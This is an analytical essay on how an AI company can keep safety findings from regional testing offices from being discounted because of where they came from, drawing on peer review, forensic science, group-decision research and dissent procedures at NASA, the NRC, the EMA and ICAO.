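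Separate results still don't show which region is right when they disagree. A company that treats a message as harmful whenever any region flags it will flag more harmless messages as it adds regions. If each of eight regions wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, the company will flag about 34% of all harmless messages. It makes more sense for someone to take a second look at a message when one region flags it.

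### When disagreement is not a discovery

Some disagreement among raters is noise. Aroyo and Prabhakaran's team repeated their study after four months. Of the 19 raters who took part both times, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Ten contradictions is not many for a rater who gives thousands of answers, but 3,199 is at least 13% of the questions that rater could have answered in both rounds.

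A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. Parrish and colleagues had three models answer 150 prompts three times each, and experts judged the answers. For one in five of the Korean prompts, a model's three answers did not all get the same safety label. Two offices that each ask a question once can therefore get different results even if their raters have identical opinions. This variation could explain a single bad answer much more easily than it could explain the Hyderabad team's 200 transcripts.

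Raters can also disagree because the instructions are unclear. In the joint test, annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and the institutes had to add a "not applicable" label for answers that made no sense. Aroyo and Taylor's team found a larger gap in a second set of 350 conversations, all rated by Americans. The raters' majority verdict differed from that of the company's own safety experts on 34% of them, and in nearly all of those cases the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. The experts write the rating rules, some of which concern company policy, such as whether the chatbot endorsed a brand. A rater in any country may see nothing wrong if they don't know the policy well.

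The professionals here flagged far more than the ordinary users did, which also suggests that ordinary users don't always notice what professionals miss. But the professionals may have been applying a stricter rule rather than spotting more danger.

Other disagreements are about values. Staff in San Francisco can believe that a Taiwanese grandmother might be upset to receive a clock without believing that clocks are unlucky, but the company still has to decide whether the model should mention this. Parrish and colleagues ask raters to judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, which helps because an answer about the clock can be safe but still inappropriate. Davani and colleagues say that their work does not treat any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's. That position is sensible for offensive comments, but it would be strange for e-cigarettes, where Singapore's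 law gives a definite answer.

So the company needs to know why the Hyderabad raters disagree before it decides how much weight to give their ratings. If the 20 messages contain a phrase that people there have used before attacking someone, the raters can point to cases, and the San Francisco team should accept the correction. If the raters mean that the messages are disrespectful, the San Francisco team can believe them and still reasonably allow the messages. If the Hindi instructions told the raters to mark any mention of a weapon, the company should rewrite the instructions and ask them again.

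The company could give the raters some of the same messages a month later without telling them, which would take very little effort. If the raters had been careless, their answers would change. If both raters flag the same 20 again, the company should ask each of them separately what the phrase means.

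## How can a review keep the origin of a finding from deciding its weight?

When the Hyderabad raters explain what the phrase means, a reviewer in San Francisco still has to decide how much weight to give their explanation, usually knowing which office it came from. A company can control what its reviewers see and when they see it. It can also check afterwards whether knowing the office affected their judgment, though that is harder than it sounds.

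### Reading the finding before the name

*Blind reading* means judging a finding before learning who produced it. A coordinator removes names and offices from the Hyderabad report and passes it to reviewers, who each record a severity score, say from 1 to 5. The coordinator then reveals the source. Reviewers may change their scores but have to write down why.

NASA uses a stricter version to choose which research to fund. Under NASA's *Standards for Dual-Anonymous Peer Review* (2023), applicants submit an anonymous scientific proposal and a separate document about the team's expertise and resources. The panel settles its grades and written evaluations before seeing anything about the teams. NASA then releases the team documents only for proposals with a realistic chance of funding, so that reviewers won't recognise the others if the teams resubmit them. The panel rates each team as uniquely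 qualified, qualified or not qualified, and must justify the highest and lowest ratings in writing. It cannot change the scientific grade at this stage.

A monitor attends the meeting and can stop any discussion of who the applicants are. Reviewers who think they recognise a team and may have a conflict of interest must privately tell the official in charge, who never confirms the guess.

A ban on changing grades after reviewers learn the source would suit severity scores, because the harm from a wrong dose of paracetamol doesn't depend on who noticed it. The probability that the finding is right depends partly on the team's record, so reviewers should rate that probability separately and be free to revise it. Anyone who lowers it after learning the source should say which number changed, such as the test's false alarm rate.

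The written revisions could also show whether reviewers discount findings because of their origin. If reviewers often lower their ratings after learning that a finding came from Hyderabad but rarely do so for San Francisco, and their reasons don't explain the difference, the company has measured this discounting without running an experiment.

The peer-review trials give mixed evidence that hiding names changes decisions. Forensic science has more evidence on how irrelevant information affects people who have already made a judgment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. An office's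 name is a much weaker hint than a confession, so it would probably change fewer.

Some forensic laboratories now have examiners study the evidence before they learn anything about the suspect, a method called *linear sequential unmasking*. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards this approach partly in response to criticism of circular reasoning, after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version, which puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. For a safety finding, reviewers would read the transcripts first, then learn the model version and filters, then the team's record. They would learn the office's name and the launch date late. A reviewer who knows the launch is in four days has a reason to find the model's answers harmless.

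But reading a finding before learning its origin may not be enough. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants used autopsy results and information about the circumstances to determine the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. They relied more on the circumstances regardless of which they saw first, and changed conclusions they had already drawn from the autopsy. The researchers think order matters little when the autopsy reveals almost nothing or settles the question. If the same is true of safety findings, blind reading would help most when the evidence is neither very weak nor conclusive, as it is for a model with a 12% chance of a serious flaw.

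### What blind reading hides and what it costs

Blind reading fails if the report reveals its source. If only one office tests in Hindi, reviewers will know where a report with Hindi transcripts came from. Translating the transcripts into English would hide the office but destroy much of the evidence. It would be better for Hindi speakers in several offices to run some of the tests, so that a Hindi report could have come from any of them. The company can also ask reviewers to guess the source after they record their scores. If there are five offices and reviewers guess right 80% of the time, the reading wasn't blind.

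Redaction can also damage a report. A coordinator who doesn't read Hindi might delete the name of an Indian bank from a phone script that works only because it imitates that bank. NASA staff may redact a proposal only if the applicant agrees in writing that the changes haven't corrupted it. A company could similarly ask the Hyderabad team to do a quick check of the redacted report.

Reviewers should know the source's record. Suppose Hyderabad and another office test equally often. Hyderabad's test catches 80% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of sound models, while the other office's test catches 60% and raises false alarms on 30%. Reviewers who cannot tell which office raised an alarm have to use the averages, 70% and 20%, which give a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Combined with headquarters' clean test, that puts the probability of a flaw at about 6%, so the company ships. If the reviewers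 had known that the alarm came from Hyderabad's more accurate test, they would have put the probability at 12% and delayed.

The coordinator can solve this by attaching the two error rates to the report without naming the office. At a company with few offices, reviewers may be able to work out which one it is, but they will at least have seen its error rates first.

Some forensic experts object to withholding context because they think context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how forensic decisions lead to convictions. If irrelevant information lowers the amount of evidence an examiner needs to declare a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply. An unfamiliar office name would instead raise the amount of evidence a reviewer at headquarters needs, letting more real flaws through. The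 objection is sound for relevant context, such as a team's record, but not for the city where the team works.

Blind reading also takes time. The National Solar Observatory says in *Why is the Proposal Review process not dual-anonymous?* that full anonymity takes substantial resources, and it did not use it for the first round of proposals for its DKIST telescope. Reviewers in that round still didn't see applicants' names, but the committee chairs did, so that they could deal with conflicts of interest. At an AI company, the coordinator would likewise know where each report came from, and could discount one from Nairobi before any reviewer saw it. The coordinator should therefore have to send every report to the reviewers.

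### A standard form for the evidence

Reviewers who get an incomplete report have to guess at the missing parts, and they can easily base those guesses on where the report came from. A standard form would leave less to guess. Every office, including the one in San Francisco, would use it to list the prompts, the model version, and the number of attempts and harmful answers. Each office would also state how often the test raises false alarms on sound models and describe how the flaw could hurt someone.

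*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI to developers, security agencies and public databases. Their forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on one from MITRE, an American nonprofit. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the location, and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product to fix a flaw. Most forms collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

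People who report flaws want shorter forms than the people who receive the reports. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the answers to a few opening questions. They consulted 49 experts and had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found. They have not tested whether the form leads to faster or better decisions yet. Most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European, so testers in Nairobi may run into problems that the consultation missed.

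If a company also wants blind reading, the location field can show only where the flaw could cause harm. Reviewers need to know this because laws differ between countries, but they don't need to know where the tester works. The tester's office can go on a separate page that the coordinator holds back, like NASA's document about the team.

The form should ask for counts instead of percentages. A team whose test has raised no false alarms on 30 sound models might write 0%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%. A result of nine harmful answers out of 200 applies to the wordings the team chose, and parents may word the question differently.

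The evidence that forms reduce discounting is indirect. In the English trial of clinicians, shared criteria may have protected ratings of strength, though the trial did not test that explanation. A form might give release staff similar criteria.

A form can also give reviewers a new excuse to ignore a finding. The Hyderabad team can't fill in the model version if headquarters never told it, and it may not know which filters will be in the public product. If incomplete reports go to the bottom of the queue, reports from the offices with the poorest access will end up there. Headquarters should fill in the fields that only it can answer. Reporters should also be able to enter "unknown", an option that Longpre and colleagues added after people trying out their form found they needed it.

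### Facts before opinions

Release staff may read a good report and still neglect it when they meet to decide. Psychologists study this problem with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which group members share some facts and each also knows some that nobody else does. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good and six bad. But each judge knows all of B's good points and only two of A's, so B looks better until they pool what they know.

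Each person at a release meeting could easily know more reasons to launch than to delay, even when the group as a whole knows more reasons to delay. Suppose a release manager, a filter engineer and a Hyderabad tester all know three reasons to launch: the model passed San Francisco's fraud tests, the filter works well in English, and the previous model caused no trouble. They also all know one reason to delay, that the new model writes much more fluent Hindi. Only the manager knows that San Francisco's Hindi prompts were machine translations. Only the engineer knows that nobody has tested the filter in Hindi, and only the tester knows that the Hyderabad prompts came from real scam messages. Each of them knows three reasons to launch and two to delay, but together they know four reasons to delay.

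Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies, in which some facts are known to only some members of a group. These groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone already knew, so inviting more people to the call may not help.

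People prefer to discuss what everyone understands. *Making better decisions in groups* points out that a grant panel may concentrate on an applicant's track record because every member knows about it. Everyone at a release meeting can discuss the launch date and the Hyderabad office's reputation, but only one person may be able to discuss a Hindi idiom.

Groups make worse decisions when members hear each other's opinions first. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) ran four experiments on this in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. In three of them, participants who received invented information about the other members' preferences were less likely to find the best option than participants who received none. Groups in a real discussion also did worse if they began by sharing their preferences, because they then paid less attention to the facts. Mojzisch told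 the British Psychological Society's research digest that 90% of group discussions begin this way.

To avoid this, release staff can each read all the evidence, privately write down the probability of a serious flaw, and send it to the coordinator. The chair then opens the meeting by asking each person what they know that the others might not. The coordinator reveals the estimates only after that, and everyone writes a second one. If the chair reads out the estimates at the start, people begin by exchanging preferences, as they did in the groups that performed badly.

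The private estimates protect the Hyderabad tester, who might otherwise see San Francisco's 4% and quietly lower their own estimate of 40%. They also show the group which disagreement to examine, because a gap that large probably means somebody lacks a fact or has read the transcripts differently.

But writing an estimate may also commit people to it, as forming an early view did in Yaniv's research. Staff should therefore read the Hyderabad transcripts before they write anything, and the company should use the second estimate.

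The hidden-profile experiments probably overstate how much a company would gain from pooling facts, because the researchers design the tasks so that the unshared facts point to the right answer. In a company, a fact that only one person knows may be that person's mistake, so somebody has to check it.

### Rerun the test or accept the result

Headquarters can neglect a finding by never testing it. A *duty to reproduce* sets a deadline: headquarters must run the Hyderabad team's own prompts, in Hindi, on the current model within, say, five working days. If it doesn't, it must accept the finding for now and use the team's figures in the risk estimate until somebody shows they are wrong. Headquarters could still decide to launch, because the duty covers only how it treats the evidence.

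No AI company appears to have published a test of such a rule, so the case for it rests on inference. The rule would make a delay a problem for the people who can end it. Also, if headquarters reran the prompts, some of the evidence would be its own, which may matter given Conlon's results.

The rule has to specify how many prompts headquarters must run. At the 4.5% rate of dangerous answers that the Nairobi team found, headquarters would need to run 66 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it reran all 200, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 10,000.

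A successful rerun shows that the model gives these answers, but not that a scammer could use them. A Hindi reader from outside the Hyderabad office should judge whether a scammer could, because automatic graders often mark answers as safe when they open with a warning. Headquarters should also record why a rerun failed, so that a flaw engineers have since fixed doesn't count as a false alarm.

The rule would become unworkable if offices filed too many reports. If ten offices each filed five findings in the week before a launch, and each rerun took one person half a day, the reruns would take 25 days of work. Headquarters would need five people working on them full time that week. Without those people, it would have to accept dozens of unchecked findings, and release staff would soon stop taking them seriously. The company could limit the rule to findings that score highly in a blind reading,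 but the offices should help set the cutoff, since headquarters has a reason to set it high.

### Acceptance rates and planted findings

The simplest way to look for discounting is to compare the share of each office's findings that headquarters acts on. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues made a similar comparison using Microsoft's records of bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if people with better reputations had reported them, and also if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near each other. A survey of 358 Microsoft employees supported these results.

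Guo and colleagues studied ordinary software faults, but an AI company that tracks safety findings in a database could repeat the analysis with little effort. The results would not prove that reviewers discount findings because of where they come from. People may earn good reputations by reporting bugs that matter, and colleagues in the same building can easily ask each other what a report means. An analyst can adjust for such differences only if the database records them.

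A company can get around this by taking old reports, putting the San Francisco office's name on half the copies and the Hyderabad office's name on the rest, and assigning them to reviewers at random. If the reviewers don't recognise the reports, any consistent difference in how they treat the two sets must come from the office name. The company should tell staff that some reports will be tests, and the coordinator has to make sure nobody delays a real launch over one.

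Detecting an effect of the office's name from yes-or-no verdicts would take many reports. Suppose reviewers act on 60% of findings under San Francisco's name, and Hyderabad's name divides the odds of action by 1.58, the ratio from the WSDM experiment. The share they act on would then fall to about 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the company would need about 300 verdicts under each name, or 60 reports for each of ten reviewers. Scores from 0 to 100 would require fewer reports, especially in a crossover trial like the English one.

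### What a higher success rate suggests

A company can also compare how often the findings it acted on from each office turned out to be right. Suppose the San Francisco and Hyderabad offices each file 100 findings in a year. Headquarters acts on 60 from San Francisco, and later tests confirm 36 of those, or 60%. It acts on only 20 from Hyderabad, and later tests confirm 17, or 85%. Headquarters seems to require much stronger evidence from Hyderabad.

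The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of *outcome test* for detecting discrimination. If one group of borrowers repays its loans more often than another, the bank may be accepting only that group's strongest applicants. But the test can mislead. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. One group of borrowers repays 71% of the time and the other 64%, because the first group contains more people far above the 50% bar, a problem statisticians call *infra-marginality*. To detect a double standard, one would have to compare the weakest applicants the bank accepts from each group.

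The company's figures could arise the same way. Suppose headquarters acts on every finding that is at least 50% likely to be real. San Francisco filed 60 findings with a 60% chance of being real and 40 with a 20% chance. Hyderabad filed 20 with an 85% chance and 80 with a 20% chance, perhaps because a bonus for each problem encourages its testers to report everything. Without discounting either office's findings, headquarters acts on 60 from San Francisco, of which tests confirm 36, and 20 from Hyderabad, of which tests confirm 17.

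A double standard could produce the same figures. Suppose each office filed 20 findings with an 85% chance of being real, 40 with a 47.5% chance and 40 with a 20% chance. Headquarters acts on all the 85% findings and none of the 20% findings, but acts on the 47.5% findings only if they come from San Francisco. It again acts on 60 findings from San Francisco and 20 from Hyderabad, and tests confirm 36 and 17 of them.

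Gaebler and Goel suggest looking at acceptance rates and success rates together. Here both point to a stricter bar for Hyderabad, because headquarters acts on a smaller share of its findings, and those it acts on prove right more often. They prove that when the two rates agree, the conclusion is correct under one main condition, which is that the proportion of findings from Hyderabad does not switch between rising and falling as findings become more likely to be real.

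The condition fails in the example with a single bar because Hyderabad filed two thirds of the findings with a 20% chance of being real, none of those with a 60% chance, and all of those with an 85% chance. The combined test would wrongly indicate discounting.

The condition held approximately in the data Gaebler and Goel examined on lending, law students, bail and police stops. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination. But they warn that the test can fail when one group is much easier to judge than another. This could easily happen with safety findings, for example if one office sends full transcripts and another sends one-line summaries.

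A company will also have far less data than researchers who study the police. Gaebler and Goel applied their test to 2.8 million police stops in California, and *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) used 4.5 million in North Carolina to show that the simple outcome test gives misleading results in practice. Hyderabad had 17 of 20 findings confirmed, so its true rate could be from about 62% to 97%. San Francisco had 36 of 60 confirmed, so its true rate could be from about 47% to 72%, which overlaps with Hyderabad's range. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20.

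The tests that confirm a finding also have to be fair. If San Francisco staff check Hindi findings with an English test, they will record many real flaws as unconfirmed. Hyderabad's success rate will then look worse than it is, which could completely hide a stricter bar for its findings.

The threshold for acting on a finding should also depend on its severity. A company should act on a 15% chance that a model recommends a fatal dose, but can reasonably ignore a 15% chance that it is rude. If one office reports mostly dangerous answers and another mostly rude ones, the thresholds for their findings should differ, so the company should compare findings of similar severity to see whether origin affects their weight.

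### Rechecking what headquarters rejected

The outcome test covers only the findings that headquarters acted on, so nobody knows how many of Hyderabad's 80 rejected findings were real flaws. About 16 were if headquarters applied the same standard to both offices, and about 27 were if it applied a double standard. For San Francisco's 40 rejected findings, the expected number is eight in both cases.

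The company can check whether headquarters was wrong by rerunning the tests on a random sample of rejected findings. If headquarters chooses the sample, it may leave out the rejections it feels most sure about, which could be the ones it got wrong. The people rerunning the tests should not know which office sent each finding or that headquarters rejected it. Mixing in a few accepted findings would help hide the rejections.

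Rechecking all 80 Hyderabad rejections would give a clearer answer than rechecking 20. A sample of 20 would contain about four real flaws with a single bar and about seven with a double standard, and chance could easily account for the difference. The full recheck would also find all the flaws the rerun can detect, which is useful even if the company never learns why headquarters missed them.

To learn how likely to be real a finding from each office had to seem before headquarters acted on it, the company can ask a reader who doesn't know the sources to estimate how likely each of the 200 findings is to be real, based on what headquarters knew at the time. Counting real flaws among the rejected findings doesn't show this. The company then compares how headquarters treated findings with similar estimates. With a double standard, headquarters would have acted on all 40 of San Francisco's middling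 findings and none of Hyderabad's, rather than treating findings with the same estimate alike, as it would with a single bar. This comparison doesn't depend on the condition that Gaebler and Goel need, but the reader must be good at judging findings from both offices.

### Which procedures to adopt first

The ranking below starts with the procedure that has the best evidence. None of the evidence comes from AI companies.

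| Procedure | Evidence that it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind reading | Real decisions in peer review, with mixed results, and forensic studies of irrelevant context | A coordinator's time and some delay |
| Written estimates, with facts before opinions | Laboratory experiments, none about distant offices | Almost none |
| Standard evidence form | Indirect, since Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested the effect on decisions | Low, but heavier for small teams |
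| Duty to reproduce | Inference from how people treat evidence they did not gather | High just before a launch |

A company should adopt these measures in a different order, starting with how it runs meetings, which it can change this week with almost no effort. The evidence form should come next, even though the evidence for it is weaker, because blind reading and the duty to reproduce both depend on it. A coordinator can hide the source easily only if it is on its own page, and headquarters can't rerun prompts that nobody wrote down.

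Blind reading is worth doing for findings that arrive weeks before a launch. In the last few days before launch, the same staff should probably rerun the test instead, because that produces new evidence about the model and redaction doesn't.

Among the audits, planted findings give the clearest evidence of discounting. Acceptance rates take the least effort to collect but are the easiest to misread. Most companies should probably begin by rechecking rejected findings, which can uncover real flaws as well as bias. An office that files only 20 findings a year will never have enough for reliable rates, so headquarters might as well recheck every finding it rejects from that office.

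## Who should be able to stop a release or record a dissent?

Rechecking rejected findings shows a company how well headquarters judged them, but it can't settle a dispute over an upcoming launch. Suppose San Francisco has rerun the Hindi prompts, an outside Hindi speaker has read the answers, and both offices have seen all the evidence. The Hyderabad team still wants a delay and the release staff still want to ship. The two sides may agree that there is a 12% chance of a serious flaw and disagree only about whether the product is worth the risk. Better procedures for reviewing findings can't help much by then. The important questions are who has the right to decide and what the other side can do without that right.

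Drug regulators, a nuclear regulator, NASA and the agencies that investigate air accidents all have formal rules for disagreements like this. The rules differ mainly in whether a dissenter can delay the decision, refer it to someone else, or only record an objection.

### The European Medicines Agency's two assessors

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many new drugs for the whole European Union. It appoints two members of its drug committee to lead each assessment, a *rapporteur* and a *co-rapporteur*, usually from different member states. The full committee then adopts an opinion, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. Members who disagree can sign a divergent opinion giving their reasons, which the EMA publishes. The European Commission makes the final decision.

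The European Medicines Agency's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* sets out how the agency picks its rapporteurs and co-rapporteurs. An AI company could copy the idea by having reviewers in two offices assess each release, provided the launch team doesn't pick the reviewers.

Other drugs win approval in one country before others recognise it. If the countries cannot agree, the case goes to the EMA, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on Article 29(4) referral procedures*. In a related procedure, one country leads the assessment and the others can object that the drug poses a potential serious risk to public health. According to EMA's *Questions and answers*, they can object only when the lead country's assessment is positive. If the countries still disagree after talks, the lead country must refer the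 case to the EMA's committee.

The objection can therefore only push toward caution, and the country that lost the argument gets a decision from a body that neither side controls, rather than a veto. For the Hyderabad team, the equivalent would be a rule that headquarters in San Francisco must send any unresolved serious objection to, say, a committee of the board.

There is less evidence on whether this makes drugs safer. The procedures show how a dissent is handled, but not how often the dissenter turns out to be right. Because dissents are published, an outsider can check by comparing later withdrawals and warnings for drugs the committee approved over a dissent with those for drugs it approved unanimously. The committee's members also have an advantage that few distant teams share, since their national agencies employ them and the EMA can't sack them for disagreeing.

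### Written dissent at the American nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear power plants, lets its staff dissent at several stages. NRC (2014) says that an informal conversation is enough in the vast majority of cases. If not, staff can ask to meet any manager, up to the chairman. While a document is still a draft, they can use the *non-concurrence process* to put an objection to the people who have to approve it. Once the agency has taken a position, they can file a *differing professional opinion* against it. A panel reviews the opinion and advises a senior manager, who makes the decision. The author can appeal.

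An AI company needs both non-concurrence and differing professional opinions, because a tester may object to a launch and then find new evidence against it a month later. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes non-concurrence as a tool for staff assigned to review a draft, so anyone else would need another route. Anyone who works for the NRC can file a differing professional opinion, and NRC (2015) expressly includes contractors. A company could offer the same option to a testing firm in Nairobi.

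The NRC checks how its dissent programmes are doing and publishes the results. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* calls the process a valuable tool that generally works as intended but could be improved. A decade later, some insiders still wanted changes. In June 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, and one of its four sessions was partly about improving both dissent processes.

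NRC staff filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, according to the agency's own chart, at an agency with thousands of employees. The low count could mean that conversations settle nearly everything, or that people don't think a formal objection is worth the trouble. Auditing whether the process runs as intended, or surveying whether its users are satisfied, would still leave the main question open. Someone would have to go back to the decisions that dissenters lost and see how they turned out.

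### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam punched a hole in its wing during launch. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) reports that investigators expected to find NASA's safety staff deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management but did not.

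The board recommended an independent *technical authority*, a group of engineers outside the shuttle programme who would control its technical requirements and any waivers. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a part that failed a requirement would need the group's agreement. If the group refused, the dispute would go to someone more senior. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that once cost and schedule pressures returned, he didn't want safety to depend on managers stepping in at the last moment.

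In June 2006 NASA had to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery even though foam on part of its fuel tank could still come loose. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) describes how the agency's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, refused to approve the flight, writing "no-go" by hand on the certificate of flight readiness. They added that they did not object to NASA going ahead, because the danger was to the vehicle and not to the crew. If the shuttle's heat shield was damaged beyond repair, the astronauts could wait at the space station for a rescue.

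Mike Griffin, the head of NASA, accepted the risk and launched. He had attended the review, so O'Connor didn't need to appeal to anyone. Griffin thought the engineers had overestimated the danger. They had classified catastrophic damage as probable over about 100 flights, but NASA planned only about 17 more. If "probable" means a 50% chance over 100 flights, the chance is about 0.7% on one flight and 11% over 17.

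Discovery came back safely, but that is almost no evidence about who was right, because on those numbers even the dissenters would have expected a safe return more than 99% of the time. The procedure did work as the Columbia board had wanted. Two senior engineers said no in writing, and the decision went to the head of NASA, who had to defend it in public.

The next test went worse, and the result was very close to what Gehman had hoped to avoid. In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Engineers and managers argued for weeks about whether it could safely bring the crew home. An independent team commissioned by NASA found that managers at the agency's Commercial Crew Program and at Boeing seemed to favour returning the crew in the capsule before they had heard everyone. Roberto (2026), in *NASA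 Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the team's finding that the technical authorities, among others, felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input. It took what the team called "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision.

NASA eventually sent the capsule back empty. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, another thruster failed on the way down, leaving a single backup. If that had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. The backup worked and the capsule landed, but the caution was probably justified.

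The independent team interviewed 66 people, and their accounts suggest why dissent was harder in 2024. Some felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision was made at one. In 2006 there had been one review and one form, with a space for each official's signature. Members of NASA's outside safety panel also think the agency confused everyone about who would decide by not declaring the thruster failure a mishap while the capsule was still docked.

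The comparison isn't quite fair to 2024, because we know about the 2006 dispute from senior officials talking to reporters, and 66 confidential interviews might have turned up shouting then too. Still, the technical authority existed in both years, and it had much more effect when somebody had to ask for its answer at a fixed moment.

Safety reviewers also need to stay independent of the programme's goals. NASA admits that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering decisions. At first it also let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself, which NASA's current head, Jared Isaacman, called "inconsistent with NASA safety culture", as Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. In its 2025 report the safety panel listed what a technical authority needs, including independence from cost and schedule pressure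 and enough resources, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. An AI company that gives its Hyderabad office a say over releases but funds the office from the product team's budget would not meet the independence requirement.

### Comments on an air accident report

When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened normally investigates. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part, as can the country where its operator is based. These rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains.

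The investigating country sends the others a draft of its final report for comment. They have 60 days to reply under the version of Annex 13 quoted in ICAO's *Processing comments on the draft final report*. The investigators must then either amend the draft to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting country wishes, append the comments to the report. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) lists a 30-day period for the 2024 edition, which a country can ask to extend to 60.

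In the model procedure that ICAO uses for training, the lead investigator decides whether to accept each comment. The investigator wrote or supervised the draft and so is not a neutral judge of criticism of it. The right to an appendix makes up for this, because an investigator who rejects a comment can't also hide it. The appendix covers only technical points on which the two sides could not agree, which keeps out disputes about wording.

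The dispute over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shows how the rule can fail. The plane, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the plane's flight-control software, which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and its French counterpart, the BEA, wanted the report to cover the crew's performance in more detail.

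According to NTSB (2022), the agency commented on a first draft in 2021, thought the revised draft still fell short, and sent longer comments. It says Ethiopia's final report left these out, linked to an earlier, outdated set, and differed significantly from the last draft the NTSB had seen. On 27 December 2022, four days after the report appeared, the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself. The BEA (2023) complained that Ethiopia had not directly appended the BEA's comments either. In The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called it "unprecedented" that the agency had no chance to review the final version.

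France had less reason than the NTSB to defend Boeing but asked for much the same thing, which weakens the suspicion that the NTSB pointed at the pilots to protect an American manufacturer. A crew's response can also matter even when faulty software caused the emergency. Anyone who reads both documents can judge this for themselves. The dispute also reverses the usual problem, because the agency left out was the large, well-known one.

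The rule also has a more ordinary weakness, because nobody can append comments to a report that hasn't been written. Seven aviation bodies complain in IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper* that, by June 2024, only 140 of the 268 investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023 were complete. Not all the rest were late, since some of the 2023 accidents had happened less than a year earlier.

An AI company could adopt the rule quickly. The Hyderabad team would write its objection, and headquarters would have to either change the risk assessment or attach the objection to it. The Ethiopian case suggests two additions. The team should attach its own objection, so that nobody else can attach an outdated version, and headquarters should not change the assessment afterwards without letting the team review it again.

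### Sign-off, stopping, escalation and recorded dissent

A company can give an office outside headquarters four kinds of power. With regional sign-off, a release cannot go ahead until the office approves it. With stop authority, the release goes ahead unless the office halts it. With escalation, the office can take its objection to the board. With recorded dissent, the office can only put its objection on record.

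Sign-off and stop authority differ in what happens when a team says nothing. If the Hyderabad team is afraid to speak, or its email goes to somebody on leave, a sign-off rule holds the model back, while a stop rule lets it ship. This is a strong argument for sign-off when a team tends to censor itself.

The argument against letting every office stop a release is that false alarms add up. Suppose a delay costs $1 million, shipping a flawed model costs $10 million, and one model in 20 is flawed. A company that ignores every alarm loses $500,000 per model on average. If only Hyderabad can stop a launch, and does so whenever its test raises an alarm, the average loss falls to about $235,000. But suppose ten offices test for the same flaw, with the same error rates as Hyderabad's, and any one of them can stop the launch. At least one will raise a false alarm on 65% of sound models. The average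 loss rises to about $670,000, so the company would do better to ignore all ten. The same is true with as few as seven offices.

This calculation assumes that the offices' errors are independent, that a delay always fixes the flaw, and that a stop lasts as long as a full delay. If a stop lasts only until headquarters has rerun the prompts, costs a tenth as much and always shows who was right, giving ten offices the power to stop a launch lowers the average loss to about $120,000. Short stops are therefore worth much more than open-ended ones, and a company can afford to let many offices order them.

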